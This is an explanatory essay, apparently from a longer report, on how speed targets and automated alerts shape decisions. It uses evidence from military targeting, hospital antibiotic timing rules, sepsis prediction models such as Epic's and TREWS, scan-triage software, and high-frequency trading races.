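The first row requires the history of a single target, which investigators could establish from Maven's logs. The other two rows require data on many strikes. Airwars has recorded at least 300 incidents of civilian casualties in Iran, according to the Miami Herald, so there are other cases to examine. Researchers would also need data on strikes that hit the right target, because many of those may also have relied on old records.

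### What has changed since the strike

The clearest documented change is extra staff. The Washington Post reported on 11 March that the United States was sending in more analysts to vet targets as conditions on the ground changed. It did not report how many analysts there were or how many old entries they had checked. In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked the Pentagon for a plan of specific steps to prevent another such strike.

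Some targeting experts want software to compare target records automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This check would be quick and would bring in evidence from outside the target database. But some mismatches would be false alarms, and commanders in a hurry could bypass the alerts, as they reportedly bypassed the warnings about old data. The check would protect much better if the software blocked a strike on a flagged site until a named person had looked at newer evidence and recorded what it showed.

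## How hospital time targets changed diagnosis

Commanders' haste and AI were both present at Minab, so their effects are hard to separate. US hospitals provide a clearer case. Since the early 2000s, officials have scored them on how quickly they treat pneumonia, heart attacks and sepsis. Most of the evidence dates from before hospitals used AI in diagnosis, so it shows what a speed measure can do without AI.

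### The evidence for a four-hour rule

Doctors give antibiotics for pneumonia when they suspect bacteria are the cause. Two large studies of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, suggested that early treatment saves lives. The Joint Commission's *Initial Antibiotic Received Within 4 Hours of Hospital Arrival*, an official definition of the four-hour measure, cites a 1997 study by Meehan and colleagues in which 30-day mortality was 15 per cent lower among patients treated within eight hours.

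Houck, Bratzler and colleagues (2004), in *Timing of antibiotic administration and outcomes for Medicare patients*, found a similar difference at four hours. They studied 13,771 patients who had not taken antibiotics before arriving at hospital. Of those treated within four hours, 11.6 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 12.7 per cent of the others. If early treatment caused the whole difference, it saved about one life for every 90 patients treated within four hours.

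But nobody assigned the treatment times at random. A confused 85-year-old with no cough takes longer to diagnose and may be more likely to die anyway. Doctors also treat the sickest people first, so early treatment can be associated with higher mortality too. Miller (2006), in *Antibiotic Timing in Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, notes that some of the Medicare data showed higher mortality among patients treated within two hours.

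Houck and colleagues also studied only people hospitalised with pneumonia, so their result can't show what happens to someone who arrives short of breath, gets antibiotics within four hours and turns out to have heart failure. Emergency doctors have to decide when to treat before they know whether a patient has pneumonia.

### Publishing the scores

US hospitals began reporting their results on ten quality measures in 2004. One was the percentage of pneumonia patients who received antibiotics within four hours of arrival. Few hospitals took part at first, so Congress tied Medicare payments to reporting, according to *Improving Quality of Care During Inpatient Hospital Stays* (2011) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. CMS reduced the annual payment increase by 0.4 percentage points for hospitals that did not report, and later by 2 points. Participation rose to 99 per cent.

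Medicare penalised hospitals for not reporting the figure, regardless of how well they scored, but some private insurers and a pilot programme paid for higher scores. The physician Robert Wachter argues in the Society of Hospital Medicine's *Door to Antibiotics Time in Pneumonia* (2008) that publication alone changes what hospitals do, through "shame and pride", even though hardly any patients seem to read the scores.

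### Diagnosis before and after

Kanwar, Brar and colleagues (2007), in *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics*, compared 518 patients admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia in the first halves of 2003 and 2005, before and after the publication of guidelines recommending treatment within four hours.

| | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Received antibiotics within four hours | 53.8% | 65.8% |
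| Admitted as pneumonia with no sign of it on the chest X-ray | 20.6% | 28.5% |
| Still had a diagnosis of pneumonia at the end | 75.9% | 58.9% |
| Average antibiotics used per patient | 1.39 | 1.66 |

In 2003, 24 of every 100 patients admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia turned out to have something else. In 2005, 41 did. Mortality did not change significantly.

Welker, Huston and McCue (2008), in *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia*, reviewed 548 patients from before and after the target time for a first antibiotic dose fell from eight hours to four. The share who met set criteria for pneumonia at admission dropped from 45.9 to 33.8 per cent, according to a table in American Medical News (2008). Yet the average time to the first dose fell only from 167 minutes to 158. Most patients were already getting antibiotics well within four hours, so the new target mainly affected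 the slow cases, which probably included many of the patients who were hardest to diagnose.

National data, however, showed no statistically significant change in pneumonia diagnoses or antibiotic use. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) examined 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10 per cent of visits before public reporting and 11 per cent afterwards, and gave antibiotics in 34 per cent before and 35 per cent afterwards.

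The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. Kanwar and Welker and their colleagues studied patients whom doctors had already diagnosed with pneumonia, while the national survey covered everyone with respiratory symptoms but did not check whether the diagnoses were right. Errors could have increased without changing the overall rate only if doctors missed more real cases while wrongly diagnosing other patients, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

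The type of incentive may also matter. Earlier research cited in the national study found that, in the pilot programme that paid for good scores, higher-scoring hospitals gave more antibiotics to patients with heart failure, asthma or chronic lung disease, who did not need them for those conditions.

Dale Bratzler, who co-wrote the 2004 paper behind the rule, told American Medical News that Welker and colleagues had studied a single institution and had not shown a systematic problem. But he also said, in *Antibiotic timeframe now six hours*, that to meet the target, hospitals had given antibiotics to patients who didn't need them. The rule almost certainly caused misdiagnosis in some hospitals, but nobody knows how common this was nationally.

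### Why wrong treatments did not lower the score

Before the rule, doctors could keep investigating an uncertain case until they had an answer. Wachter and his co-authors argued that the rule created a strong incentive to give antibiotics within four hours, even if doctors were still unsure. Mark Metersky, a lung specialist quoted by HCPLive, warned that doctors might have to do this to score 100 per cent. In his 2006 review of 86 Medicare patients with pneumonia, 22 per cent had symptoms or test results unclear enough to delay treatment.

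The definition of the measure made this worse because hospitals counted only patients diagnosed with pneumonia both in the emergency department and at discharge. If a patient received antibiotics after three hours and turned out to have heart failure, hospitals excluded the case.

Suppose 100 people arrive with symptoms that could mean pneumonia, and 60 of them have it. Tests confirm 45 of those 60 cases within four hours and the other 15 later.

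| | Doctors wait for the tests | Doctors treat everyone early |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia patients treated within four hours | 45 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Hospital's score | 75% | 100% |
| People without pneumonia who get antibiotics | 0 | 40 |

The 40 unnecessary treatments don't affect the score, but they can cause side effects, encourage drug resistance and lead to *C. difficile*, a serious bowel infection that can follow antibiotic use. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it can happen without anyone falsifying a record.

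A hospital could also raise its score by having doctors see patients sooner, which left more of the four hours for diagnosis and less need to guess. In the national study, patients with respiratory symptoms waited an average of 38 minutes to see a doctor at the highest-scoring hospitals and 66 minutes at the lowest-scoring ones. Patients without such symptoms also waited less at the high-scoring hospitals, so staff there did not seem to be moving possible pneumonia cases ahead of other patients, a risk that *Pay for performance for antibiotic timing in pneumonia* (2006) had described.

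### How the rule ended

In April 2007 the National Quality Forum, which endorses US health measures, replaced the four-hour limit with a six-hour one. In a CMS memo, *Change in Composition of the National Inpatient Hospital Quality Pneumonia Measure Set*, Poyer (2008) gives "unintended consequences" as one reason for the change. CMS could not drop the four-hour version until January 2009 because it had written that version into its payment rules.

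Hospitals could also now leave patients out of the measure if their diagnosis was unclear on arrival. This removed some of the pressure to guess, but hospitals still did not have to count wrong treatments. In preliminary data from 2006, about 79 per cent of patients received antibiotics within four hours and about 90 per cent within six.

The infectious disease specialists' society dropped the number of hours from its guidelines and asked only that patients receive the first dose in the emergency department. According to Relias Media's *Rule emphasizes quality and cost savings*, CMS removed the timing measure in its 2012 payment rule but kept a measure of whether doctors chose the right antibiotic. The American Academy of Emergency Medicine reviewed the evidence and rated the timing measure "not acceptable/not appropriate" in its *Time to Antibiotics* (2023).

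### Heart attacks: faster treatment, the same mortality

In the same 2012 rule, CMS kept a time target for heart attacks, door-to-balloon time. This is the time from a patient's arrival until a cardiologist opens the blocked artery, usually by inflating a small balloon inside it. Doctors can identify most patients who need this urgently from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity that takes only minutes.

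In *Door-to-Balloon Time and Mortality among Patients Undergoing Primary PCI*, Menees and colleagues (2013) found that the median door-to-balloon time at US hospitals fell from 83 minutes in 2005 to 67 in 2009. The share of patients treated within the 90-minute target rose from 60 to 83 per cent. But in-hospital mortality hardly changed, from 4.8 to 4.7 per cent, and 30-day mortality did not change significantly either.

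NEJM, which published the study, reported on its blog that some experts feared people would misread the result. They thought it reflected a growing and changing group of patients more than a failure of the target.

| | Ordinary patients | High-risk patients | Overall mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 900, of whom 4% die | 100, of whom 12% die | 4.8% |
| Later | 850, of whom 3.6% die | 150, of whom 10.8% die | 4.7% |

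Mortality falls by a tenth in each group, but the overall figure barely changes because more of the patients are high-risk.

Nallamothu, Normand and colleagues (2015), in *Relation Between Door-to-Balloon Times and Mortality After Primary Percutaneous Coronary Intervention*, tested this explanation by separating differences between individual patients from the trend over time. A patient treated ten minutes sooner had about 8 per cent lower odds of dying in hospital. If faster treatment caused all of that difference, treating patients 16 minutes sooner would have cut mortality from 4.8 to about 4.2 per cent. But the underlying risk of the treated population rose over the same period, which could have cancelled out the gain. The difference between individuals may also overstate the benefit of speed, since complicated patients take longer to treat and die more often.

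The targets also count time only from the patient's arrival at the hospital. The artery may have been blocked for hours by then, so 16 minutes can be a small part of the total delay. *Impact of call to balloon time on 30-day mortality in contemporary practice*, a British study, measures from the emergency call instead. It found that delay still mattered, especially for high-risk patients.

Hospitals saved some of the time by letting emergency doctors call in the catheter team without waiting for a cardiologist to agree. In a 2006 study, Elizabeth Bradley and colleagues found that door-to-balloon time was about eight minutes shorter at hospitals that did this. The cardiologist's opinion had also been a check on whether the patient needed the procedure.

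False alarms are common. David Larson and colleagues reported in 2007 that 14 per cent of 1,335 patients sent for an urgent angiogram had no blocked artery that explained their symptoms. In 2012 James McCabe and colleagues reported that 36 per cent of 411 activations at two San Francisco hospitals were false, under a broader definition that included patients who never had the angiogram. Neither study compared hospitals with and without a time target, so these figures don't show that the target caused the false alarms.

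A false activation of the cardiac catheterization team calls staff away from other work and can expose the patient to an unnecessary invasive test. But the cardiologist looks at the arteries before opening one, and can stop if there is no blockage. A doctor who gives antibiotics for suspected pneumonia often has no equivalent check before the first dose.

### How much harm delay does in stroke and sepsis

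The case for speed is strongest in stroke, because it draws on randomised trials. In 2014 Jonathan Emberson and colleagues combined data on 6,756 patients from nine trials of alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots, and compared how many recovered with little or no disability.

| Time from first symptoms to treatment | With alteplase | Without | Extra recoveries per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
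| Up to 3 hours | 32.9% | 23.1% | 10 |
| 3 to 4.5 hours | 35.3% | 30.1% | 5 |
| More than 4.5 hours | 32.6% | 30.6% | 2 |

The trials randomly assigned patients to the drug but not to a treatment time, so people treated early may have differed from those treated late. But each row has its own comparison group, which removes much of this problem. For thrombectomy, Jeffrey Saver and colleagues found in 2016 that about five fewer patients in every 100 lived independently for each extra hour before blood flow returned.

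Even in stroke care, doctors can't safely skip the diagnosis. Some strokes come from bleeding rather than a clot, and alteplase could kill those patients, so everyone has a brain scan before receiving it. Hospitals can, however, shorten the wait for the scan.

The evidence on delay is weaker for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Christopher Seymour and colleagues (2017) studied 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals in New York State and found that each extra hour before antibiotics was associated with 4 per cent higher odds of dying in hospital. Since 22.8 per cent of the patients died, this amounts to roughly seven more deaths per 1,000 patients for each hour of delay.

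The effect of delay varies widely around the average. Vincent Liu and colleagues (2017) studied the records of 35,000 Californian patients and estimated that an hour's delay raised mortality by 1.8 percentage points in septic shock, where blood pressure falls dangerously low, but by 0.3 points in the mildest cases.

Both studies used hospital records, so patients who were hard to diagnose may account for part of the effect. A Dutch trial published in 2018 avoided that problem by randomly assigning 2,672 patients with suspected sepsis to receive antibiotics in the ambulance or only after reaching hospital. The ambulance group got antibiotics about an hour and a half sooner, yet 8 per cent of each group died within 28 days. Few patients in the trial were in shock, so it doesn't rule out a large benefit for those who are.

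### The US sepsis measure

CMS has required hospitals to report on a sepsis measure called SEP-1 since October 2015. Within three hours, staff must take blood cultures, measure lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen) and give antibiotics. Some patients also need a large volume of fluid, a second lactate test or drugs to raise blood pressure. A patient's care passes only if staff complete every required step on time.

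Hospitals that passed the SEP-1 sepsis measure more often seemed to save more lives, but *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (Rhee, Train and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that the measure explains this. The researchers read the records of 590 patients at four teaching hospitals. Of those whose care passed, 11.9 per cent died, compared with 16.1 per cent of the rest. The researchers then adjusted for progressively more differences between the patients. An odds ratio below 1 means that patients whose care passed had lower odds of dying.

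| Differences taken into account | Odds ratio for death |
|---|---|
| Hospital only | 0.60 |
| Also age, other illnesses and background | 0.71 |
| Also source of the infection | 0.71 |
| Also how ill the patient was | 0.86 |
| Also signs of a complex case, such as confusion | 1.08 |

The apparent benefit disappeared, but with only 81 deaths, the final estimate is very imprecise. Its confidence interval, 0.61 to 1.91, is consistent with either a substantial benefit or a substantial harm.

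SEP-1 is also a poor test of fast antibiotics. Late antibiotics were the first recorded failure in only 42 of the 255 cases that didn't pass. Too little fluid accounted for 79, and a missing repeat lactate test for 50.

Hospitals had coded all 590 patients as having sepsis, but the reviewers judged in hindsight that something other than a bacterial infection was mainly responsible for the illness in 155 of them (26 per cent). The sample did not include people who received antibiotics for suspected sepsis and left with a different diagnosis, because hospitals select SEP-1 cases by their sepsis codes.

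Despite these doubts, CMS began using SEP-1 scores in setting Medicare payments in fiscal year 2026, which started in October 2025. That year's rule dropped four other measures from the agency's reporting programme but kept SEP-1, according to the Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program* (2026). In April 2026 CMS proposed adding sepsis to a separate programme that penalises hospitals for excess readmissions, according to *HHS's Increasing Focus on Sepsis* (Anishchenko and Murphy, 2026). Readmissions are an outcome that matters to patients, but counting them would not show how many people received antibiotics for sepsis they didn't have.

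### When a time target is likely to help

The hospital evidence suggests three conditions, though nobody has tested them together. The first is that staff can make the diagnosis quickly and do so before they treat. This is usually true of the heart attacks and strokes that hospitals treat under time targets, but not of pneumonia or mild sepsis. Since 2021, international sepsis guidelines have advised antibiotics within an hour for probable sepsis or possible shock, but allowed up to three hours for investigation when sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock. HMS's *2026 CQI Performance Index* (2026), a scorecard for Michigan hospitals, likewise limits its three-hour antibiotic target to sepsis with low blood pressure.

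The clock also needs a starting point that staff can't easily move. Arrival time is hard to change, but using it leaves less time for patients whose illness becomes clear only later. SEP-1 addresses this by starting the clock when the patient meets the last of three criteria. One is a clinician's written note of suspected infection, so a doctor can start the clock later by delaying the note. An organisation that uses such a starting point should also report the time from arrival, since delaying the note wouldn't shorten it.

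Finally, someone has to count the wrong treatments, which Michigan hospitals have shown is feasible for pneumonia. In *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults*, reviewers checked 17,290 patients treated at 48 hospitals against set criteria for symptoms and chest images. They found that 12 per cent had an inappropriate diagnosis, in most cases because the images did not support it. Under HMS's *2024 CQI Performance Index* (2025), hospitals earned points for giving antibiotics quickly in septic shock and could lose points for treating too many people with questionable pneumonia. A hospital that gave everyone antibiotics early would therefore gain points for speed but risk losing points for treating patients who never needed them.

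## How clinical alerts use up attention

To treat sepsis within three hours, a hospital first has to notice it. Hundreds of US hospitals use software that continuously checks patients' records and alerts staff when a patient seems likely to have or develop sepsis. Other software warns about drug doses, overdue tests and suspicious scans. Every alert, even a wrong one, takes some of a doctor's or nurse's attention. People who get many alerts tend to respond to a smaller share of them, which is known as alert fatigue.

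### From trigger to response

Clinical software raises an alert when a score passes a threshold. The sepsis model from Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the level that triggers an alert. The alert may be a pop-up that blocks the screen, a message in an inbox or a mark beside the patient's name. A pop-up interrupts whatever the person was doing, while a message can wait for hours. Dwell time is how long the alert stays open before the person accepts or overrides it. Treatment comes later, often from someone else. Bedside monitors also sound alarms, but Xie, Liu and He (2026) treat these alarms separately in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* because they have different triggers and need different responses.

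When an alert appears can affect whether prescribers act on it. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, observed prescribers on three cardiac wards in London. One pop-up required them to assess the patient's risk of blood clots, or give a reason for overriding the alert, before they could prescribe anything. During ward rounds, when junior doctors typed prescriptions as the team moved from bed to bed, they overrode 14 of 15 of these alerts, compared with 6 of 19 at other times. Staff usually did the assessments in the afternoon, so many of the overrides probably just postponed the task. The pop-up also led to at least one mistake, when a doctor forgot to press the override button and a patient's potassium went unprescribed.

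### The price of an earlier warning

A patient's risk score tends to rise as sepsis develops, so a lower threshold gives an earlier warning but also flags more people who will never have sepsis. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 40 of whom will develop sepsis, and staff have four hours in total to look into the alerts.

| Threshold | Sepsis cases flagged | False alarms | Time for each alert | Cases staff recognise |
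|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24 | 58 | 176 seconds | 20 |
| Medium | 32 | 192 | 64 seconds | 19 |
| Low | 36 | 384 | 34 seconds | 14 |

The accuracy in the first row is similar to what *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports for one US health system. The other two rows are invented. The last column applies the earlier search model, with the same invented values (*q* = 0.9 and τ = 60 seconds), to the time staff spend looking for signs of sepsis in a flagged patient's record.

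False alarms increase quickly because 960 of the 1,000 patients don't have sepsis. Flagging one more per cent of those patients adds about ten false alarms, while flagging one more per cent of the sepsis patients adds less than half a case. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one adds 17 false alarms for each extra sepsis case flagged, and moving from medium to low adds 48.

In this example, staff recognise the fewest cases at the low threshold, even though it gives the earliest warnings and flags the most cases. A hospital could avoid this by giving staff more time, but they would need about 20 hours instead of four to spend 176 seconds on each of the 420 alerts.

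Repeated alerts add to the load because a patient's score can stay above the threshold for hours. Wong and Currey's team calculated that staff using the newest version of Epic's model would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. A hospital can greatly reduce the number of alerts by silencing further ones about a patient for eight hours after the first, but most of the remaining alerts are still false alarms.

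### How often people override alerts

A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. The range is wide partly because hospitals use different alerts and count overrides differently. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that clinicians overrode 64 per cent of 102,887 alerts in a South Korean emergency department, where warnings appeared beside the order instead of blocking the screen.

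*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue, using about 1.6 million reminders and drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The first was overload, in which people have too much information to sort through. The second was desensitisation, in which people stop noticing an alert they have seen many times.

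The results fitted overload better than desensitisation. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept any given reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, their acceptance of six newly introduced reminders should have declined over time, but it did not. The number of patients a clinician saw in a year also made no difference, although an annual total doesn't show how rushed someone was when an alert appeared.

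The 30 per cent drop is large enough to cancel the benefit of adding a reminder. The typical clinician received about three reminders per visit and accepted roughly 20 per cent, or 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, acceptance would fall to 14 per cent, or 0.56 per visit. This assumes the extra reminder causes the drop, which the study can't establish, because clinicians who get more reminders may also have different patients. Either way, removing repeats looks like an easy first step. They made up about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts.

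### What overrides and dwell times can't show

If 12 per cent of a sepsis model's alerts are right, a doctor who judged every alert perfectly would override 88 per cent of them. A doctor who overrode 88 per cent at random would have the same override rate but dismiss about 88 per cent of the real cases the model flagged. To tell the two apart, someone has to check which overrides were right.

The South Korean data contain some hints that doctors were overriding alerts selectively. They overrode 57 per cent of alerts about the most urgent patients and 69 per cent of those about the least urgent. Trainees overrode more often than senior doctors (64 per cent against 56 per cent), which doesn't fit the idea that experienced doctors ignore alerts because they already know the answer. However, senior doctors received fewer than 2 per cent of the alerts and may have treated different kinds of patients.

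Dwell time is just as hard to interpret. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* (Amroze, Field and colleagues, 2019) traced 799 alerts about the medicines of older patients who had just left hospital. A Massachusetts medical group had sent the alerts to doctors' inboxes in 2010 and 2011. The logs showed what the doctor did immediately after opening 616 of them. In 208 cases, the doctor went straight to the patient's record and spent a median of 64 seconds on the alert and the record together. In the rest, the alert stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds.

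Doctors often came back to an alert later, so fifteen seconds is not necessarily a sign of carelessness. By the end of the day after someone opened the alert, they had taken some action on another 330 of the 799 alerts, leaving 261 with no action. Looking at any part of the patient's record counted as action, so some of it may have had nothing to do with the alert. In an earlier trial, the alerts had neither increased follow-up visits nor reduced readmissions.

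A doctor who knows the patient well may quickly see that an alert doesn't apply, while another doctor, clearing an inbox before lunch, may barely read it. The log may record 15 seconds for both. One prescriber in London admitted to "clicking without sometimes looking". A long dwell time can also mislead, since an alert may stay on the screen while the doctor is on the phone.

Doctors' responses seemed to depend more on the type of alert than on the number of messages in the inbox, which had no clear effect. Doctors went straight to the patient's record after 55 per cent of alerts that recommended a change of medication, 47 per cent of those that recommended a test and 28 per cent of those that only gave information.

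### Two sepsis systems

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Random guessing would give 50 per cent on this measure, the area under the curve. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, but they found 63 per cent.

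Singh explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had defined the start of sepsis as the moment clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which is of little use once they have. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) cites a later analysis in which the model's score fell from 87 per cent to 53 per cent when researchers used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

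Johns Hopkins University developed the other system, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), and introduced it at five hospitals in and around Maryland. Clinicians who open a TREWS alert can see what triggered it and record whether the patient appears to have sepsis.

| | Epic, version 1 | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays or visits | 38,455 | 469,419 |
| Share with sepsis | 7% | 2% |
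| Share that triggered an alert | 18% | 7% |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 82% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 25% |

TREWS appears much better on the last two rows, but the two research teams defined sepsis differently and studied different patients. The Michigan test also excluded alerts that came after doctors had intervened, whereas the 82 per cent for TREWS appears to include some of these.

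Epic's model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, of whom only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. The alert could have made the most difference for those 183, but staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one. If staff had rechecked patients at every alert, they would have done 109 checks for each case of sepsis that developed within four hours, according to Patient Safety Solutions. The researchers' alert threshold was within the range that Epic recommended, although Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reported that Epic objected to it as low.

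The developers of TREWS gave up some speed to avoid false alarms. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes how, after feedback from clinicians, they made the version at one hospital wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. Across the five hospitals, clinicians recorded a judgement on 73 per cent of TREWS alerts within three hours and on 89 per cent eventually. At one large health system using Epic's model, staff acknowledged only 13 per cent of alerts in 2023. Accuracy, training and the way each hospital built the alerts into its work may each explain part of this difference.

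### Did a prompt response to TREWS save lives?

In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues reported on 6,877 sepsis patients whom the TREWS alert system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others, a relative reduction of about 19 per cent. Among sepsis patients at the same hospitals, prompt confirmation was also associated with antibiotic orders nearly two hours sooner.

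Nobody assigned patients to a prompt or a slow response, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert about a real case when the patient lacked typical symptoms or was severely ill in other ways. These patients may be more likely to die however quickly clinicians respond. Clinicians also dismissed more real cases in the evening and at night, when other parts of patients' care may also have been worse. Adams and colleagues adjusted for illness severity, but hospital records don't include everything a doctor sees at the bedside. The study's senior author, Suchi Saria, also founded the company that sells the system.

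Randomised trials of other alerts give better evidence that alerts can help. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues (2024) randomly chose when each of 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals would switch on a sepsis alert. The alert used a simple rule based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness, not AI. Among some 60,000 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15 per cent lower with the alert. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a trial of a machine learning alert in Thailand. With the alert, 68 per cent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60 per cent under usual care.

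Even a fairly inaccurate model can be useful when a pharmacist is ready to act on each alert. In a 2022 trial in a Cleveland emergency department, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues sent the first Epic model's alerts to both doctors and pharmacists for a randomly chosen half of flagged patients. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the other half, and spent more days alive and out of hospital.

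### Both systems in 2026

In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals train on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four health systems, and it beat the first version at all of them. When they set both versions to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old one. The new version's warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

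The score needed to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy its threshold from elsewhere. The model's scores are also unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, which was the case for 30 per cent of sepsis patients at Michigan. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the model saves lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

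Bayesian Health now sells TREWS commercially. The FDA (2026) cleared it on 30 April for adults in emergency departments and hospitals, but its flag, "Sepsis Risk High", must not be the sole basis for a diagnosis. The FDA's file compares TREWS with an earlier AI tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, so the word "first" is wrong in CIDRAP's headline, *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. Sepsis ImmunoScore works only for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture, whereas TREWS monitors everyone. In September, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare had approved an add-on payment for using TREWS.

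### Scan triage and time to notification

Scan-triage software also sends alerts, and US regulators assess it partly on speed. Under the federal rule, the software can notify a clinician that a scan may be urgent, but it can't mark the image or remove a scan from the queue. Companies seeking clearance usually report the software's accuracy and how long it takes to send an alert, called time to notification. This measure excludes the time before a doctor looks at the scan, so an alert opened an hour later scores as well as one opened immediately.

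An alert alone may not get a scan read sooner. Thomas O'Neill and colleagues (2021) studied software that looks for bleeding in the brain at a busy US hospital. The hospital introduced the software in three stages. Pop-ups on a side monitor and then marks on the list of scans did not shorten the wait for a radiologist. The wait fell only when radiologists began reading flagged scans first, after which it averaged 12 minutes for flagged scans and 15 for unflagged ones.

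In a 2024 study of about 10,000 head scans, Cody Savage and colleagues found that similar software did not improve radiologists' accuracy, which was already about 99 per cent, or shorten the time they took to report bleeding.

False alarms can also slow radiologists down. Andrew Del Gaizo and colleagues (2024) studied bleed-detection software at a US service whose radiologists read scans remotely. The software correctly cleared 92 per cent of the normal scans, but only 21 per cent of its flags were right because so few scans (2.7 per cent) showed bleeding. Radiologists took 9 minutes 40 seconds on average to read a normal scan that the software had flagged, and 8 minutes 38 seconds to read one it hadn't.

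Over 4,464 false alarms, that extra minute adds up to 77 hours, or nearly four minutes for every bleed the software flagged correctly. Some of the extra time may be because the scans were harder to read, since an image the software misclassifies may also look odd to a radiologist.

The evidence is better in stroke care, where the alert reaches a team that can treat the patient immediately. As described earlier, hospitals in Houston, Sweden and Catalonia began treatment sooner after introducing such software, but the Californian hospital, where the stroke team was often already at the scanner, did not. It is less clear whether patients recovered better.

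### Scans the software does not flag

Radiologists still read unflagged scans, but patients whose bleeding the software misses may wait longer. In Del Gaizo and colleagues' data, the software missed 384 of 1,576 bleeds, or 24 per cent. If a department read all flagged scans first, those 384 patients would wait behind the flagged patients, 79 per cent of whom had no bleeding.

A missing flag could also make radiologists less careful. In a 2023 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, six radiologists read chest X-rays with and without results they believed came from an AI. Without these results, they missed 2.7 per cent of the abnormal X-rays. When the supposed AI wrongly called an abnormal X-ray normal, they missed up to 33 per cent. A missing flag is a weaker signal than an explicit "normal", so the effect in scan triage may be smaller.

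Del Gaizo and colleagues found no sign that radiologists rushed through scans with bleeds the software had missed, and the radiologists spent slightly longer on these than on scans with bleeds it had flagged. But the study counted a bleed only if a radiologist reported it, so if the software and the radiologist both missed one, the study recorded the scan as having no bleed.

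## What replaces human review in high-frequency trading

Radiologists still read every scan, whether or not triage software flags it. In high-frequency trading, computers send and cancel orders within millionths of a second, so no person can accept or reject each one first. That makes it automated trading rather than decision support, but it shows how firms and regulators try to control errors when there is no time for human review.

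### Why microseconds pay

Most stock exchanges process messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a trading firm is offering shares at £10.01 when a jump in the futures market makes them worth £10.03. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, while rivals send orders to buy. If a rival's order arrives first, the rival gains 2p a share at the firm's expense. A rival whose order arrives even a microsecond (a millionth of a second) too late gets nothing. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) calls this latency arbitrage, in which fast traders act on public information before slower ones can update their prices.

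Ordinary market data show only the winner of such a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) identified the losers by using London Stock Exchange messages that included failed attempts to buy or cancel. The data covered 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

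| What they measured | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Frequency | About one race a minute for each FTSE 100 stock |
| Most common duration | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Share of trading volume | About 20% |
| Share of wins and losses going to the top six firms | Over 80% |
| Value of an average race | About half of the smallest price step |
| Cost to the market | About 50p for every £10,000 traded |

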